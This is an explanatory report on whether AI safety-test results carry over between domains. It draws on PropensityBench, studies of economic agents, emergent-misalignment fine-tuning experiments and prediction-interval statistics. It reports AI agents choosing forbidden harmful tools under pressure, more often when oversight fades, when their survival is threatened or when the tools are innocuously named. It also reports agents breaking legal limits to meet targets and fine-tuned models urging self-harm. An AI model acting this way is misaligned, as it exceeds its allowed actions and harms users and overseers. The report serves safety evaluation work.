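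The experiment also varied the harmful tool's name. One version used a name that revealed the danger, for example by mentioning a forced escalation of privileges. The other gave the same tool a harmless name but kept the description and the warning. o4-mini's unsafe rate rose from 15.8% with the revealing names to 59.3% with the harmless ones. The models could state the rules, since when asked, they answered more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the harmful tools.

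The table gives each model's unsafe rate with the revealing name, followed by its rate with the harmless one.

| Model | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6.7% → 26.9% | 11.7% → 46.7% | 14.7% → 49.8% | 8.8% → 38.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7% → 33.2% | 7.9% → 48.8% | 16.0% → 46.2% | 21.2% → 60.1% |
| o4-mini | 4.3% → 36.5% | 10.3% → 60.5% | 31.3% → 72.4% | 17.4% → 67.5% |
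| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.6% → 33.0% | 16.2% → 44.9% | 34.3% → 59.5% | 33.4% → 56.5% |
| o3-mini | 12.9% → 33.7% | 27.7% → 43.7% | 51.1% → 61.1% | 40.8% → 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.2% → 49.3% | 43.8% → 58.1% | 57.7% → 67.0% | 54.7% → 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0% → 55.9% | 57.1% → 61.2% | 61.5% → 67.7% | 56.3% → 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2% → 80.6% | 61.4% → 81.4% | 73.5% → 85.6% | 70.7% → 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% → 58.3% | 63.8% → 73.7% | 80.6% → 81.2% | 81.8% → 85.0% |
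| Qwen 3 8B | 53.6% → 70.2% | 70.7% → 79.4% | 78.7% → 84.1% | 77.2% → 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.7% → 74.3% | 77.2% → 77.4% | 80.0% → 78.1% | 81.3% → 84.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% → 74.0% | 74.1% → 82.3% | 86.0% → 86.8% | 90.5% → 93.9% |

With the revealing names, the models rank in almost the same order in every domain (rank correlations run from 0.88 to 0.99). Their unsafe rates also vary across domains in much the same way. All 12 models had their lowest unsafe rate in biosecurity, and ten had their second lowest in chemical security. The paper suggests that training on so much code gives models more knowledge of cybersecurity, and that developers may not yet have trained them to refuse self-proliferation. Whatever the reason, this shared pattern seems to reflect the domains more than any one model.

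The response to names is better evidence that a model can have the same weakness across domains. In all four domains, harmless names raised o4-mini's unsafe rate by 32 to 50 points and changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's by less than 4. The models that responded most to the names in one domain generally did so in the others, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. Some of this agreement could have arisen because models with unsafe rates already near 80% had little room to rise. But the correlations are slightly higher, at 0.88 to 0.97, when the changes are measured in log-odds, which mostly removes that problem. A tester who had seen o4-mini's results in three of the domains could have correctly predicted a large effect in the fourth.

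There is much less evidence for the six pressures. GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 55.2% of runs when oversight faded and in 35.7% when its survival was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4 was most affected by scarce resources (17.3%) and least by offers of power (7.2%), while Llama 3.1 8B's rates all fell between 65% and 69%. These figures pool the four domains, and the domain figures pool the six pressures, so they can't show whether GPT-4o's order of pressures was the same in biosecurity as in cybersecurity. When the paper takes all 12 models together, each pressure has a similar effect in every domain, but that could also happen if half the models were like model D and their differences cancelled out.

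### What the four domains have in common

*PropensityBench* chose its domains for their clear ethical boundaries, their potential for catastrophic misuse, and their link to capabilities that future models might plausibly acquire. Nearly every scenario is therefore a clear case, with a forbidden tool and a stated consequence. The benchmark doesn't cover domains where people would disagree about what the model should do, such as advice to patients or disputes between landlords and tenants. The paper lists financial systems as future work.

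The scenarios also share a template. In all four domains the safe tool fails, a warning names the harmful one, and the pressure builds in the same 12 steps. If a model tends to give up on a tool that keeps failing, it would do so in every domain, and this would look like a general weakness. A different set-up might give different results, as with agents' configurations in the section on scheming. The consistent effect of tool names may hold for agents under this kind of pressure but not for a chatbot without tools.

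A study with more varied domains found very different results. For *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Aymara, a company that sells safety evaluations, wrote a short policy for each of ten domains and generated 25 prompts to test each policy. Aymara dropped 24 of the 250 prompts after an automatic check showed that the judge had scored them inconsistently. The average share of safe responses ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, where the best model reached only 45.5%.

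Splitting the variation in each study's scores by source shows how much the two differ. The figures for *PropensityBench* use the revealing names.

| Source of variation | *PropensityBench* | *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | 87% | 15% |
| Differences between domains | 10% | 64% |
| Everything else | 3% | 21% |

The last row combines the strengths and weaknesses specific to one model in one domain with chance variation. Chance probably matters more in the second study, where each score comes from only about 20 prompts.

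You could predict a score in the four dangerous domains mostly from which model it was, but in the other ten the domain would be a better predictor. A hospital with no debt results for its own chatbot would therefore do better to look at other models' results on debt questions. If most models do badly on them, its own probably will too, even if it did well on medicine.

### When a pressure changes its effect

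Economic tasks test more directly whether a model's order of pressures stays the same. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) gave eight models five economic roles, such as managing a portfolio or setting wages. Each model faced the same decision under three conditions: it had only a performance target, the user asked it to break a rule, or someone else in the scenario, such as a manager, pressed it to break one.

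Across all tasks, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to than when they only had a target to meet. But at least four of those six showed the opposite pattern on a rule limiting how much of a portfolio can go into one risky asset. No model broke this limit at a user's request, but with only a target to meet, two models broke it in more than 90% of their actions and two more in over 30%. The comparison covers one rule and probably not many more than a dozen cases of each kind, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

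Ling and colleagues also ran longer simulations in which the target rose every ten rounds. The models played two roles, one with a portfolio limit and one with a minimum wage, and by the last ten rounds no legal action could meet the target in either. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the portfolio limit in all of those rounds but never paid a worker less than the minimum wage. Qwen3-Max broke the portfolio limit in 60% of them and paid an illegal wage in all of them. A tester who had seen only the wage task would have reported that GPT-5.4 follows the rules even when it can't meet its target legally.

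Good results on some kinds of harm can also be a poor guide to results on another. In the main test, GLM-5 had the lowest rates of all eight models for breaking numerical rules (2.7%), deception (7.0%) and discrimination (0%), but the highest rate for misusing private information (41.7%).

In ambiguous cases, a pressure may even have the opposite effect. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) presents 200 business dilemmas in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, each with a company rule that might not suit the situation. It adds five kinds of pressure to break the rule. People disagreed widely about what to do (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

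When breaking the rule would earn them a bonus or a promotion, people broke it in 20.1% of cases, up from 10.9%. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which broke the rule in most cases without any pressure, did so less often when they stood to gain from it. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training discourages models from serving themselves. In *PropensityBench*, by contrast, most models still did more harm as the pressure grew when they were offered power and recognition. The two tests used different models and methods, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a pressure will have the same effect when the rule itself is debatable.

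Kawarada and colleagues report results by domain only as similarity to people's choices, where 1 means identical. Under pressure from a superior, GPT-4.1 scored 0.94 in advertising and 0.68 in finance. The gap may be because GPT-4.1 responded differently to superiors in the two domains, or because people did.

### Emergent misalignment

Some experiments show bad conduct spreading from one domain to many. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) using only computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

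The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model was learning something from the apparent intent behind the code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread to a small set of internal signals that the model had before fine-tuning. Blocking these signals during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. The effect was larger when the same amount of bad data covered more domains.

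Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions from the same domain as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not be counted as misbehaving just for giving more of it. For nearly every dataset they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

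They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, is a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest, so newer models may be more resistant. But Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method reached less of it than of the others. Ministral also lost almost seven points on capability tests, so part of its shift may be a general loss of skill. Model size made no clear difference. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

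The damage was broad but uneven. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment, yet they shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found uneven effects, which they could partly predict from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning. So where the damage appears depends on the model as well as the bad data.

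Fixes also carry over unevenly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Strengthening an internal signal for honesty then raised the honesty score to 79.4%, well above its original level, but reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2%.

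These emergent misalignment experiments do not show that a vulnerability profile will transfer to new domains, because they compare a model before and after a change in its training, while a profile compares domains within one finished model. Suppose that bad data adds one unit of log-odds in every domain. A rate of 2% in medicine would become 5%, and a rate of 40% on debt would become 64%. The training would affect both domains equally, but a tester who knew only the 5% could not predict the 64%. Ordinary models may have uneven profiles because developers trained them against some harms more than others, and the experiments provide little evidence about that.

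The experiments do give the hospital a reason to repeat its tests in every domain after fine-tuning the chatbot, even if the new data are only about billing. An unexpected rise in one domain after an update would be another reason to retest them all.

### Predicting the rate in a new domain

Suppose testers have measured unsafe rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in four domains (invented figures), and want to predict the rate in a fifth. A calculation in percentages would give a range from −36% to 74%, which makes no sense, so they convert the rates to log-odds: −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and −0.41. The mean is −1.73, which corresponds to an unsafe rate of 15%, and the standard deviation s is 1.09. With k domains, the 95% prediction interval is

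mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the root accounts for how far the new domain may fall from the mean, and the 1/k accounts for uncertainty about the mean. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For four domains it is 3.18, so the interval is −1.73 ± 3.88, or about 0.4% to 90% when converted back.

Testing more domains helps less than one might hope. The table assumes that the mean and the standard deviation stay the same.

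| Domains tested | 95% interval for the typical domain | 95% interval for one new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% to 50% | 0.4% to 90% |
| 16 | 9% to 24% | 2% to 66% |
| Unlimited | 15% exactly | 2% to 60% |

With 16 domains, the testers know the typical rate fairly well. They still can't say much about the next domain, because domains really do differ, and no amount of testing elsewhere will change that. (If they ran few cases in each domain, some of the measured spread is noise, and the true intervals would be a little narrower.)

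The interval is narrower for a model whose rates are close together. The same formula, applied to the four rates with revealing tool names in *PropensityBench*, gives 3% to 30% for o3 and 0.5% to 83% for o4-mini, even though their overall unsafe rates are only about five points apart.

Results from other models can narrow the range considerably. If nobody had tested o4-mini on self-proliferation, its scores in the other three domains alone would put the rate anywhere from almost 0% to 98%. But the other 11 models' log-odds were on average 0.54 higher on self-proliferation than in those three domains. Adding this difference to o4-mini's average log-odds in the three domains gives a prediction of 18.5%, with an interval of about 8% to 38%. The measured rate was 17.4%. The method was less accurate for o3, predicting about 18% when the measured rate was 8.8%.

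All these intervals assume that the new domain is like one drawn at random from the kind already tested. In practice, testers choose domains because they are important or because clear test cases are easy to write for them. If all four tested domains have clear rules, the interval describes a fifth domain with clear rules. It may be badly wrong for an ambiguous domain, where the model may be undecided and the score depends on whose policy the judge applies.

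In the study of 20 models, the average unsafe rates in nine domains would predict a rate between 2% and 69% in the tenth, privacy and impersonation. The actual rate was 76%. This could be due to chance, since privacy and impersonation is the most extreme of the ten domains, and if each had a 5% chance of falling outside its interval, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Still, the miss occurred in a domain where the rules are debatable. In one prompt, the user asked for a few lines of song lyrics and told the model to say that they came from Adele's next album. The judge passed a model that added a note saying it had invented the lyrics, and failed one that played along with a story about a leak. Some developers would see the second response as harmless fun and would never have trained their models to avoid it.

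### What testers can say about an untested domain

The hospital's testers can still say something useful about debt before they test it, provided that they state what each claim depends on.

| Claim about debt questions | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "The unsafe rate is probably between 0.4% and 90%." | Results from four domains, and a reason to think that debt resembles them |
| "The unsafe rate is probably near 20%, because most models do badly on debt." | Other models' results on debt, and results for all the models in several shared domains |
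| "Deadlines will probably make its answers worse." | A similar effect of deadlines in every domain tested, with similar prompts and tools |
| "It is safe enough to use." | Test cases about debt |

The third claim is a prediction to check early, because Ling and colleagues found that a pressure can have a large effect in one task and none in another. The first claim is hardly worth making, except to show a manager how little one can infer about debt from the medical results.

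A small direct test is usually more informative than any of these predictions. If the hospital writes 30 realistic debt questions and the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 3 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its unsafe-answer rate runs from about 2% to 27%, much narrower than the 2% to 66% the hospital would get from testing 16 other domains. The older results can help it decide which questions to write. For example, if deadlines caused problems in medicine, some of the 30 questions should involve a bill due today.
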